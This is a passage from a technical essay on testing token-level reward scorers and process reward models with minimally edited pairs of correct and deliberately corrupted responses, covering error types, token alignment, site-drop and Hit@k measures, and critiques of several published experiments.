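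Leaving the ending unchanged gives the cleanest comparison, since each later word matches one in the original. Rafailov and colleagues did this with the altered salary, and Zhao and colleagues did it when they compared token scores. But the edited copy then contradicts itself, like the clinic summary that gave two different days, so the score may also fall at the second "180". Whoever confirms the pair needs to know in advance whether such a contradiction counts as a second error. It need not count as one when measuring the site drop, since it comes later and the edit caused it.

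A regenerated ending is closer to what a model would write after making the mistake. But the model may add new errors or fix the planted one, and a single ending shows only one of many possible outcomes. Both versions also need new endings, because if only the copy gets one, a difference in total reward may come from the new ending rather than the error.

Instead of sampling the rest of the solution, one can work out the consequences by hand and insert 170, 130 and £130. This keeps the wording identical and makes the test easy to repeat. The copy then differs from the original at four numbers, but the last three follow correctly from the first. This makes the pair a good test of whether a scorer penalises only the first number or all four.

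Cutting the text off after the edit works well for testing continuation success, where a model finishes both versions from there. Whole-response rewards are not very useful for cut texts, because a solution may get a low reward just for being unfinished.

### Lining up the tokens

A scorer works on tokens, so the researcher has to find the edit site in the two lists of tokens. When there is one edit, a program can remove the tokens that the two lists share at the beginning and at the end. The remaining tokens are the edit site.

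The result depends on how the model divides up numbers. If "180" is one token, the site is "180" in the original and "170" in the copy. Some models give each digit its own token, and then the site shrinks to "8" and "7". With invented scores:

| Digit | Score in "180" | Score in "170" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Third | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The site drop is 0.9 if the site is the second digit alone and 0.4 if it is the whole number. The third digit is "0" in both versions, but it follows a different digit and may get a different score. Either definition is defensible, but using the whole number makes it easier to compare models that split numbers into tokens differently. The researcher should choose a definition before looking at the scores.

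Averaging over the site only works if each version has at least one token there. Suppose the planted error drops the zero from "180", so that the copy says "12 × 15 = 18." If each digit is a separate token, both versions have the "1" and the "8", and a scorer that reads from left to right gives these tokens the same scores in both. Removing the shared tokens leaves "0" in the original and nothing in the copy. The copy becomes wrong only at the full stop, where the number ends too soon.

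The remedy is to widen the site by one token, so that it covers "0" and the full stop in the original and only the full stop in the copy. If the original tokens score 0.2 and 0.0 (average 0.1) and the full stop in the copy scores −0.7, the site drop is 0.1 − (−0.7) = 0.8. The copy also has to be cut after the full stop, because if it were cut right after "18", the model could add the missing zero and carry on correctly. Repairs can involve deletions too. Zhao and colleagues give the example of removing a mistaken factor of one third from a formula for the volume of a cylinder.

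Grammar can also widen the site. Fu and colleagues made token labels from their captions by marking a token in the copy as wrong if it had no counterpart near the same place in the original. When "One duck is swimming" becomes "Four ducks are swimming", a comparison like this marks "ducks" and "are" as wrong along with "Four", although they changed only to agree with it. Changing "Three ducks" to "Four ducks" avoids the problem because the noun and verb stay the same.

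With labels of this kind, correct tokens also far outnumber wrong ones. The better of Fu and colleagues' two detectors matched the labels on 98.9% of tokens in held-out captions, but more than 95% of tokens were correct, so approving every token would score above 95%. The detector's mean average precision for the wrong tokens, which measures how well it ranks them above the correct ones, was 45.7 out of 100.

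Measuring off-site changes also requires alignment. If each digit and symbol counts as one token, the minus sign in the cinema solution is the 14th token of the original but the 13th of the copy that says "18". A program that subtracts scores position by position would compare the minus sign with the "4" of "40" and mismatch every later token. It has to shift the copy by one position after the edit to compare each token with its counterpart.

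## Which kinds of error can be planted reliably

Some errors are unsuitable for this test, however carefully they are planted. Changing 180 to 170 in the cinema solution puts one wrong number in a known place. Deleting a safety warning from medical advice may do far more harm, but it leaves no wrong word where a token score could drop.

### What a good planted error needs

A planted error must make the edited copy certainly wrong, because otherwise a scorer that doesn't react may be right. The wrong tokens must be identifiable so that the site drop can be measured there. The edit should not change the wording or truth of any other sentence. The text should stay plausible, since a scorer can mark down gibberish without understanding the task. The error should also matter to the quality of the response, because a reward model learns from people's overall preferences, and people may not care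 about a minor error.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose a response says that a shop opens at 9, an hour before the café opens at 10. Changing 9 to 8 makes "an hour" false too. Changing "an hour" to "two hours" makes the sentence consistent again, but then the copy differs from the original in two places. The most reliable errors are in facts that the rest of the response doesn't depend on.

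### Names, dates and quantities

Errors of fact come closest to meeting every requirement, provided the prompt contains the facts. Suppose a club's notice says that Priya chairs the committee, Tom keeps the accounts, and 48 members will attend the annual meeting on 12 May. In a summary of the notice, an editor could make any one of these changes:

- "Priya chairs the committee" becomes "Tom chairs the committee"
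- "on 12 May" becomes "on 19 May"
- "48 members" becomes "35 members"

"Tom" is a better replacement than a film star's name because it already appears in the notice, so a scorer can't reject it merely for being out of place. But if the summary later uses "she", the pronoun no longer fits. The replacement must also refer to someone or something else, so changing "Mumbai" to "Bombay" plants no error because both names refer to the same city.

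Dates are often tied to other details in a response, so changing one can create a contradiction. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested automatic measures of factual accuracy on correct answers that they had damaged to four increasing degrees. One example answers a question about who the United States won its independence from. The mildest version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, but still says that Congress voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2" and calls the holiday the Fourth of July. A scorer could use these contradictions to catch the new date without knowing any history.

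The date is also irrelevant to the question. The first three damaged versions keep the statement that the colonies were no longer under British rule, and only the last changes "British" to "Spanish". Changing that word alone would have made a better planted error. Two evaluators compared the damaged answers with an expert's versions for 20 questions, without knowing which were which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. This supports the severity grading but doesn't show that each answer is a clean edit.

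In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) checked for consistency more strictly. They planted errors in source passages, had three language models answer questions from those passages, and had the same models judge every answer against the original passages. Each edit had to be of the intended type, change the answer to the question, fit the context, contradict the original and leave no trace of the original answer. A language model did most of the checking, and 275 of the 300 edits passed. Most of the failures were changes of name or number, but changes of place and ranking, which were fewer, failed at higher rates. The 300 edits were selected and unevenly divided among types, so the differences between types are only suggestive.

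One planted error changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to a 35% rise. The passage gives that season's total attendance but not the previous season's, so a reader can't detect the error from the rest of the text. Changing the figure to 50% would have been a worse choice because a reader might accept it as rounding.

### Arithmetic, operators and negation

An arithmetic slip such as "12 × 15 = 170" is easy to confirm and usually matters. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had a language model put a plausible calculation error, logical inversion or sign flip in the middle of correct solutions. They reviewed 200 of the altered solutions by hand and found that 98% kept the style of the original. Every one they accepted as valid reached a wrong final answer because of the error, which is good evidence that the errors were real and important. But for the final answer to change,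 later lines must have changed too, so these copies aren't minimal edits.

A flipped operator can make an unchanged number wrong. If "180 − 40 = 140" becomes "180 + 40 = 140", the plus sign is wrong because the cinema pays the £40. The 140 is now also wrong as the sum of 180 and 40, although it is still the right answer to the question. It is cleaner to flip the operator in a formula that has no result next to it:

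- "Profit = ticket sales − film hire" becomes "Profit = ticket sales + film hire"

The formula must not appear elsewhere in the response in its correct form.

Negation reverses a claim with very little editing. Replacing a word is safer than inserting "not", because both versions then have a token at the edit site:

- "The museum is open on Mondays" becomes "The museum is closed on Mondays"

Inserting "not" can also make a sentence ambiguous. "She resigned because of the report" is clear, but "She did not resign because of the report" may mean that she stayed or that she left for another reason, and the second reading is true if she did leave for another reason. A negation can also conflict with the next sentence, for instance if the museum response goes on to recommend a Monday visit.

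### Reversed implications and missing premises

Many logical errors lie in the relation between statements, so it is hard to blame a particular word. Reversing an implication is a simple case:

- "If a number is divisible by 4, it is even" becomes "If a number is even, it is divisible by 4"

The copy is false, since 6 is a counterexample, but the edit site now runs from the first phrase that moved to the last and includes words that are fine in both places. A smaller edit is to insert "only" before "if" in "A number is even if it is divisible by 4". But the sentence is not yet wrong at "only", because it could still end "divisible by 2". It becomes false at "4", which is the same in both versions.

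Reversing a true implication sometimes produces another true one. For example, a triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and the reverse also holds. An editor therefore needs a counterexample before counting a reversed implication as wrong.

Reversing a statement in ordinary prose tends to affect the sentences around it. In a passage that Selvam and Ghosh changed, the jury found for the defence, the company won and its share price rose. If the jury finds for the plaintiff instead, the company has to lose and its share price has to fall. Changing only the verdict makes the story inconsistent, but changing the rest to match spreads the error over several phrases.

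A missing premise is harder still to locate. Take this step in a geometry solution:

- "x is a length, so it is not zero. Dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5" becomes "Dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5"

Without the premise, the division isn't justified, because x = 0 also satisfies the equation. One could place the error at the word "Dividing", at the conclusion or at the gap before them. If the question already specifies that x is a length, the deleted sentence was only a reminder and the copy may be acceptable.

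A planted error can make more than one step of a solution wrong. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce several kinds of error into correct mathematical solutions, and labelled every step as right or wrong. Solutions with a missing premise had an average of 2.5 wrong steps out of 12.7, those in which one step contradicted another had 1.6, and those with circular reasoning had 2.8. Volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and found more than 92% of the modifications correct, so several hundred of the 6,216 cases could still be faulty.

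Missing premises were also harder to detect. On a 0-to-100 scale for telling right steps from wrong ones, 14 open process reward models averaged 54.4 on missing premises and 61.5 on statements that contradict known facts. People scored 81.6 and 84.8. But a scorer that detects a missing premise may lower its score at a different step from the one the researcher chose. The fairest test is to list the affected steps in advance and add up the drops in score across them.

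### Proofs that a program can check

In formal mathematics, a program can check every step, so we can be certain that an argument is wrong. Lean 4 is a computer language for writing proofs, and its type checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules and the stated assumptions. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) used Lean 4 to build 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. The theorems come from a collection of 488 olympiad-level problems.

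Claude Opus 4.5 used five strategies to make the incorrect versions, with 50 pairs per strategy. The table includes results for two models that compared the proofs in each pair. A model got credit only if it chose the correct proof both when it came first and when it came second, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Strategy | Incorrect version | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
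| Minimal variation | A correct proof with one small change | 46% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | A failed proof with comments that defend it | 52% | 34% |
| Python code | Python in place of a Lean proof | 72% | 100% |
| Forced mistake | A new proof with a typical model error | 50% | 12% |
| Verbose proof | A long new proof with a flaw | 60% | 2% |

Only the minimal variations are suitable for testing token scores. In one example, assumption h1 is a < b and h2 is b < c. The correct proof uses them in the order "h1 h2" to conclude that a < c. The incorrect proof uses "h2 h1", which the type checker rejects even though the theorem is still true. The other strategies involve writing new proofs, adding comments to failed ones or switching to another language, so the incorrect proof has no nearly identical correct version.

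Ulusan and colleagues generated three candidates per theorem for each strategy. They kept candidates that Lean could parse but its type checker rejected, and screened out superficial faults such as an unexpected symbol. They needed the type checker because the instructions for minimal variations allowed changes that might be harmless, such as replacing one automatic proof method with another that also works. The Python answers were not checked in Lean. Candidates from all the other strategies probably were, but the paper numbers its strategies inconsistently, so this is not certain. The researchers also inspected 50 of the 250 pairs by hand, ten from each strategy.

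The type checker confirms that a proof fails, but it doesn't show whether the text is plausible or whether the error tests the intended ability. CompassJudger scored perfectly on Python, where it only had to recognise the wrong language, but it almost never chose correctly when the incorrect proof was long. An average over all five strategies would hide both results.

### Rewordings and false assumptions

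A good test also needs edits that should not change the score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to edit mathematical solutions, and compared harmless rewordings with changes that should lower the score. They tested two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The table gives the average change in the score of the whole solution.

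| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style had little or no effect on either model's scores, but logical faults affected the two models differently. False assumptions lowered Qwen's scores sharply on average, though a substantial share of those solutions kept nearly their full score. Skywork's scores fell less. The results for unrelated questions are unclear, because Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork penalised them heavily and Qwen hardly at all, but their averages suggest the opposite.

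Some of these edits would make poor planted errors. The numerical edit changes the question but not the solution, so the response has no edit site. In one example, the edit changes Jeff's walk to work from 3 miles to 8, while the solution still uses 3. To adapt this edit for a token score, one would keep the question and change the 3 in the solution.

An added assumption can be unjustified and still have no effect on the calculation. This may be true of one solution about remainders, where the added remark is that a and b are both greater than 20 and the solution then continues "accordingly". Skywork's model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so a small drop in its score could be correct. Qwen's model is meant to detect the first wrong step, so its score should drop sharply. The difference between Skywork's −0.15 and Qwen's −0.78 may come partly from the models measuring different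 things.

The checking may also have affected the results. GPT-4o checked all the edits, and the researchers then reviewed those that had moved a score by more than 0.5 and dropped any faulty ones. A false assumption that was actually harmless would probably change the score little, so it would not be reviewed and would count as a missed error. A "harmless" rewording that accidentally introduced a mistake might lower the score a lot and be removed. Both effects would help produce the reported pattern of models that ignore style but miss faults in logic.

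Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that such models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning is too strong to rest on these tests alone. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched, although the solution was as fluent as before. Each solution also gets a single score, which is the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step's score for Skywork, so neither shows whether the drop came at the error.

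### A wrong dose and a deleted warning

The adult limit on British packs of 500 mg paracetamol is eight tablets in 24 hours. An editor could take a response that repeats this limit and change "eight" to "sixteen". If the prompt includes the leaflet, the edited copy is certainly wrong. The error is a single word and could lead to serious harm. If the response also includes "two tablets up to four times a day", that phrase would contradict the new limit, so it is best to leave it out of both versions.

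The direction of the change also matters. Lowering the limit to six contradicts the leaflet too, but nobody would take too much as a result. Some American packs of the same strength give a limit of six, so without the leaflet the edited copy might not be wrong.

Now suppose the response continues with "Do not take it with other medicines that contain paracetamol. You can take it with or without food." The copy leaves out the warning about other medicines. Everything that remains is true, so no remaining word can be marked as the error. Widening the edit site to the next token helped when "180" lost its zero, but here it would mark "You" as an error, even though it begins a correct sentence.

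A model could also add the warning later. Suppose a finished response earns 1 if it contains the warning and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the model goes on to include the warning 90% of the time after the sentence about the dose, and 70% of the time after the sentence about food. If the response then ends, that chance drops to zero. The sentence about food has an advantage of −0.2 and the end marker has an advantage of −0.7, so most of the drop in expected reward comes from the end marker, a token that both versions share.

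Researchers can't measure a site drop for an omission, but they can compare the rewards for the whole responses or look for an off-site change at the end marker. Instead of deleting the warning, they could reverse its meaning, for example by changing "unsafe" to "safe". This creates an edit site, but it tests for a false statement rather than a missing one.

On the 0-to-5 damage scale in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), removing a detail is level 2 and replacing it with a wrong one is level 3. This ranking suits general-knowledge questions, but a missing warning can be more dangerous than a wrong date.

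### A compliant sentence in a refusal

Suppose someone asks how to get into another person's email account, and the model replies: "I can't help with that. If you have lost access to your own account, try the provider's recovery page." An editor could keep the refusal and replace the second sentence with one that starts to give the instructions.

The new sentence has to contain something usable to be clearly harmful, which makes the test data hazardous. A vague sentence such as "There are several ways to do this" is safer to write, but people may disagree about whether it is a violation. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by a safety classifier and found much disagreement of this sort. They attributed 19.4% of the errors to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some cases counted under both. They judged the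 cases by their own policy, so another team might have got different figures.

It is also hard to say which token makes the sentence harmful, because its first few words could often still lead to another refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find the first unsafe token by sampling continuations from each point in a response. A model may produce harmful text even after a harmless word, so a language model must also judge that the text so far is already unsafe. This method could help researchers choose where to edit, but the result depends on both the model that writes the continuations and the judge.

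There is little direct evidence about token-level safety scores on edited pairs. The closest test is of HaloGuard, a classifier that reads a response as a model writes it and can stop the output. Lenin and colleagues, who developed it, made 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The classifier from their first round of training flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

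Lenin and colleagues concluded that the HaloGuard classifier was mostly judging the prompt. About 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training did little to discourage this. A test that plants harm only at the start of a response could miss the fault. But HaloGuard is a safety filter, not a training reward, and the two responses in each pair were written separately, so the result doesn't show how a small edit would change a token-level reward.

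*SafeSteer* and *Safety Reconstructed* offer only indirect evidence. *SafeSteer* (2026) selects safety-related tokens by comparing log probabilities. It picked only refusal openers such as "Sorry" when responses were limited to one token, and mostly line breaks when the responses came from the base model. The first result is a reason to keep the opening of a refusal the same in both versions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) replaces the words that a classifier marks as most harmful and checks whether the text becomes safe, but it edits prompts rather than responses.

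### How the edits compare

These ratings are judgements based on the arguments and experiments above. They assume that the prompt contains the relevant facts and that someone checks each pair.

| Edit | Certainly wrong | Wrong tokens clear | Nothing else changes | Plausible | Matters | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Site drop |
| Changed date | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Site drop, if the date matters |
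| Changed quantity | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Site drop |
| Arithmetic slip | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Site drop |
| Flipped operator | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Site drop, with no result beside it |
| Negation | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Site drop, by replacing a word |
| Reversed implication | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Sum of falls over the affected text |
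| Missing premise | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Sum of falls over the affected steps |
| Wrong maximum dose | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Site drop |
| Deleted warning | Fair | None | Good | Good | Good | Whole-response reward |
| Compliant sentence in a refusal | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Sum of falls over the sentence |

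## Measuring the drop, and what the experiments found

Once the tokens of an edited pair are aligned, computing the site drop takes one line of code, but the result is hard to interpret by itself. A drop of 0.5 is large if most tokens score between −0.1 and 0.1, and small if they range from −5 to 5. The same text may also contain other drops that are just as large. Researchers have handled these problems in different ways, so their main figures can't be compared directly.

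### Four measures on one example

This example uses the two equations from the cinema solution and counts each number or symbol as one token. The copy changes the first "180" to "170" and keeps everything else. The scores are invented. Each one is the change in a reward model's running score when that token is added, as in RED.

| Position | Token | Original | Copy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
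| 2 | × | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | = | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 180 or 170 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | − | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | = | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 140 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 12 | . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| | Total | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The site drop is 0.8. To compare it with drops from other responses or other scorers, one can divide it by the standard deviation of the token scores in the original, which is 0.2 here:

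normalised site drop = site drop ÷ standard deviation of the original's token scores = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

Normalising can make a tiny drop look large when a scorer gives nearly the same score to every token. If the standard deviation were 0.001, a site drop of 0.004 would also give a normalised drop of 4. But the penalty on the wrong number would be 200 times smaller, so it would have little effect on training unless the algorithm rescales the scores. Researchers should therefore report the raw drop as well.

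The site's share of the total fall shows how much of the lost reward the scorer assigns to the error:

share = summed fall at the edit site ÷ fall in total reward = 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 80%

In the clinic example, where the summary gave two different days, the share was only 25%. The share makes sense only for scores that add up to a reward, and it becomes unstable when the total hardly changes. If the total had dropped by 0.05, a drop of 0.8 at the site would give a share of 1,600%. It is safer to sum the drops at the site over all pairs, then divide by the sum of the drops in the total.

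In the example, the off-site scores fall by 0.4 at the second "180", which now contradicts the line before it, and rise by 0.2 at "140". The net change is a fall of 0.2, but the sum of the absolute values, 0.6, better shows how much the scores moved. If the scorer reads from left to right, any score change at a token before the edit points to a mistake in the code, such as misaligned tokens.

Hit@k tests whether someone could find the error from the scores without seeing the original. The researcher takes the copy alone, finds where the running score falls most steeply, and counts a hit if that place is within k tokens of the edit. In the example, the lowest score in the copy is −0.4 at the second "180", two tokens after the edit, so it is a miss for Hit@1 and a hit for Hit@2. A comparison with the original would have picked out "170", where the fall from the original score to the copy's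 is twice as large.

A hit rate means little without the rate that guessing would achieve. A random guess among the 12 tokens has a 3 in 12 chance of landing within one token of "170", or 25%. Every token in the example is within seven positions of the edit, so for Hit@7 the chance rate is 100%. In a text of 120 tokens, the two chance rates would usually be 2.5% and 12.5%. One way to allow for guessing is to calculate what fraction of the guesser's misses the scorer avoids:

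corrected hit rate = (hit rate − chance rate) ÷ (100% − chance rate)

A scorer with a hit rate of 80% and a chance rate of 60% has a corrected rate of 50%.

### 304 errors and 120 repairs

Zhao and colleagues measured the normalised site drop on a few hundred pairs. Their token scores come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a language model's internal state at each token as a short list of active features. The autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model they used, has 65,536 possible features, of which about eight are active at a typical token. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as spheres or volumes.

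To score a token, the method compares its features with those of the tokens in other solutions to the same question, giving most weight to the closest matches. It averages the similarity over the correct solutions (s⁺) and over the incorrect ones (s⁻), and takes the difference:

S = ρ (s⁺ − s⁻)

The factor ρ is 1 when half of the solutions are correct and shrinks towards zero as the split becomes more uneven. In an invented example with an even split, "180" has a similarity of 0.80 to the correct solutions and 0.77 to the incorrect ones, so its score is 0.03. "170" has similarities of 0.73 and 0.76, so its score is −0.03. The site drop is then 0.06, and if the standard deviation across the original is 0.1, the normalised drop is 0.6.

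An appendix works out what the difference in similarity measures on average:

average of (s⁺ − s⁻) = k̄ ÷ (p(1 − p)) × (P_k − p)

Here p is the model's success rate on the question, P_k is the success rate after weighting each solution by its similarity to the text so far, and k̄ is the average similarity. A token tends to score above zero if solutions that resemble the text so far succeed more often than average. A training algorithm needs a slightly different quantity, the chance that the model will succeed if it continues from this point. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the way they train a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that the two correlate. They made the edited pairs partly to test the assumption that they do.

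They started with 976 training problems and 1,864 solutions, 904 correct and 960 incorrect. Removing solutions with unclear step boundaries or steps that were hard to edit left 403 correct and 507 incorrect ones. Qwen3-32B then chose one step in each and either planted an error or repaired one. After the same model had judged both versions blind, 304 planted errors and 120 repairs remained. Fewer than half of the 910 candidates, and fewer than a quarter of the original solutions, produced a usable pair.

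Zhao and colleagues recomputed the scores for both versions of each solution. They kept the comparison solutions and the right-or-wrong labels fixed, so only the edit could change the result. They also cut both versions right after the edit and sampled 32 continuations from each. The score changes below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Planted errors (304) | Repairs (120) |
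|---|---|---|
| Mean change in score | −0.58 (−0.70 to −0.47) | +0.16 (+0.06 to +0.25) |
| Continuation success before the edit | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Continuation success after the edit | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean change in success | −0.57 (−0.61 to −0.54) | +0.17 (+0.12 to +0.22) |
| Pairs where success fell | 95% | 23% |
| Pairs where success rose | 4% | 62% |

Both average score changes are in the right direction, and neither interval includes zero. The score changes are in standard deviations and the success changes are in probabilities, so it is a coincidence that they are nearly equal, at −0.58 and −0.57 for errors and 0.16 and 0.17 for repairs.

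Score changes varied widely between pairs. The width of the confidence interval for planted errors implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.0. If the changes followed a bell curve, the score would not have fallen at about 28% of the planted errors. For repairs, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the score would not have risen in about 38% of cases. These estimates are rough because Zhao and colleagues report the share of pairs that moved in each direction only for continuation success. They still suggest that a single token's score is an unreliable guide to whether that token is wrong, even though the average effect is clear.

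The continuation results also show that most of the planted errors were real and important, since harmless changes would not have cut the success rate from 0.74 to 0.17. This was in doubt because one model both wrote and judged the edits, so it could have approved "errors" that were not really wrong. The evidence for the repairs is weaker, since success fell after 23% of them. Some of those falls are probably sampling noise. With 32 continuations per version and a success rate near 0.15, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.09, so a repair with no effect would often seem to do harm. Other repairs may have fixed one mistake but left an earlier one in place.

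Repairs raised the score only about a quarter as much as planted errors lowered it, whereas a score for local correctness should change by about the same amount in both cases. Continuation success shows nearly the same ratio, as we would expect if the score follows the model's chance of success more than the correctness of the step. This evidence is weak, though, because the repairs may have been less accurate than the planted errors and may have involved different kinds of step.

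Comparing the drop in score with the drop in continuation success for each pair would be a better test. If the score estimates advantage, it should drop most at the errors that reduce success the most. Zhao and colleagues had both numbers for every pair but report only the averages. In their data, nearly every planted error lowered the chance of success, so local correctness and advantage mostly predict the same drops in score. The few errors that left success unchanged would be the most useful to examine, because the two predictions differ there.

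They also compared scores only at the edited tokens, so their average would be the same whether the error lowered only those scores or every later score in the solution by an equal amount. A lasting fall could easily happen with their method, because the score depends on how the text so far compares with other solutions, and a solution that has gone wrong may continue to resemble other wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average, their update depends only on how a token changes the expected score, so a penalty shared by every possible next token cancels out. This reduces the harm a lasting fall would do in training, but the penalty cancels only over many samples, so it could still make training noisier.

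Scores for tokens before the edit may also change, because the autoencoder decides which features are active using a threshold that can depend on all the tokens in a solution. An edit near the end can therefore slightly alter the features near the beginning. Reporting the score changes away from the edit would have been easy, since the scores for all the tokens were already available. The experiment also had no neutral edits, so some of the 0.58 may be due to the change in wording itself.

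### Finding the steepest fall

A scorer with a large average site drop may still give its lowest score to a token elsewhere in the solution. This is likely with Zhao and colleagues' method, which gives low scores to punctuation and to filler words such as "we", even in correct solutions.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the steepest fall is where the error is. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from examples of good behaviour. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to estimate, at each token, the probability D that the text belongs to a good solution. The token score is the log odds:

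v(t) = log D(t) − log(1 − D(t))

A probability of one half gives a score of 0, and a probability of 5% gives about −2.9. This score covers all the text so far, unlike RED's differences, so a new token's effect is the change from the previous score.

The good solutions in training are expert demonstrations and the model's own solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The bad ones are model solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions that a program has deliberately corrupted. Of the classifier's several versions, the dense version learns from every token, while the interval version learns from every fifteenth token and copies each score back to the tokens before it, so the score changes only once per block of 15.

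For the test, Fanconi and colleagues used school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K. They took solutions with correct answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and made one change in the reasoning of each, either swapping an operator or altering a number. The final answer stayed as it was. They then looked for the largest one-step fall in the score:

fall(t) = max(0, v(t−1) − v(t))

Hit@1 counted a hit if this fall came within one token of the edit, and Hit@7 if it came within seven. The two measures are the same for the interval version because it uses blocks. The table shows results for classifiers built on three language models. The chance rates are derived from the gains over chance that Fanconi and colleagues report, and the last column corrects for guessing as described above.

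| Classifier | Test | Hits | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense, Hit@1 | 47.6% | 11.4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense, Hit@7 | 54.9% | 31.3% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Interval, Hit@7 | 65.5% | 52.3% | 28% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dense, Hit@1 | 65.8% | 12.1% | 61% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dense, Hit@7 | 80.6% | 33.1% | 71% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Interval, Hit@7 | 86.1% | 56.0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense, Hit@1 | 62.0% | 11.7% | 57% |
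| Qwen3-4B | Dense, Hit@7 | 70.3% | 31.8% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | Interval, Hit@7 | 78.9% | 52.9% | 55% |

The abstract gives the highest figure, 86.1%, but guessing would have achieved 56%. The 65.8% for Hit@1 is arguably the better result, since guessing would have achieved only about 12%. The raw figures can be misleading. As the test gets easier, Qwen2.5-7B's hit rate rises from 47.6% to 65.5%, while its rate corrected for chance falls from 41% to 28%. In the dense version, it tends either to find the error almost exactly or to miss it by a lot, since its steepest fall was more than seven tokens away in 45% of solutions. It was also the least accurate of the three classifiers, although the solutions came from a model in its own family.

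The reported chance rates for the two windows differ by a factor of less than three, which is puzzling. In a long text, a uniformly random guess would be about five times as likely to land within seven tokens of the edit as within one, because the wider window covers 15 positions instead of 3. Fanconi and colleagues call the rates empirical but don't explain how they calculated them.

All the planted errors were in numbers or operators, so a scorer whose steepest fall always came at some number, right or wrong, would beat guessing among all the tokens, including words like "the". Guessing only among the numbers and operators would be a fairer comparison.

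Some misses may not be failures of the scorer. After an operator flip such as "180 + 40 = 140", the steepest fall may reasonably come at the result instead of the operator. A tolerance of a few tokens allows for this, but it may not be enough when the solution uses the original value of a corrupted number several lines later and the steepest fall comes at that contradiction.

A hit also doesn't always show that the scorer detected the error. Fanconi and colleagues searched for the steepest fall only in the corrupted solution. If the score always falls sharply at the first result in a solution, and the edit happens to be there, the test counts a hit even though the mistake didn't cause the fall. Running the same search on the original solutions would reveal this, because the steepest fall should be somewhere else when there is no error.

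### Training and testing on the same kinds of error

A more serious problem is that the classifier had already trained on errors like those in the test. An appendix lists the corruptions that the program applied to GSM8K solutions during training:

- flipping the signs of arithmetic operators
- changing numbers by small random amounts
- swapping the final answer with an earlier number

The planted errors in the test were operator swaps and altered numbers. A language model wrote the solutions, so they differed from the expert demonstrations, but the types of mistake were the same.

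This overlap helps because an expert solution and its corrupted copy are an edited pair with opposite labels. Suppose the training data contain the correct cinema solution, labelled good, and a copy with "170", labelled bad. The opening "12 × 15 =" appears once under each label, so the best estimate for D there is one half and the score is 0. The continuation "170" appears only under the bad label, so D should be close to zero. If the classifier outputs 5% there, the score falls by 2.9 at the edit.

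Fanconi and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no labels for individual steps, and the classifier was indeed trained without labels marking the corruptions. But the pairs still contain that information, because the first token that differs between the two versions is the error, so training on them is close to training for the test.

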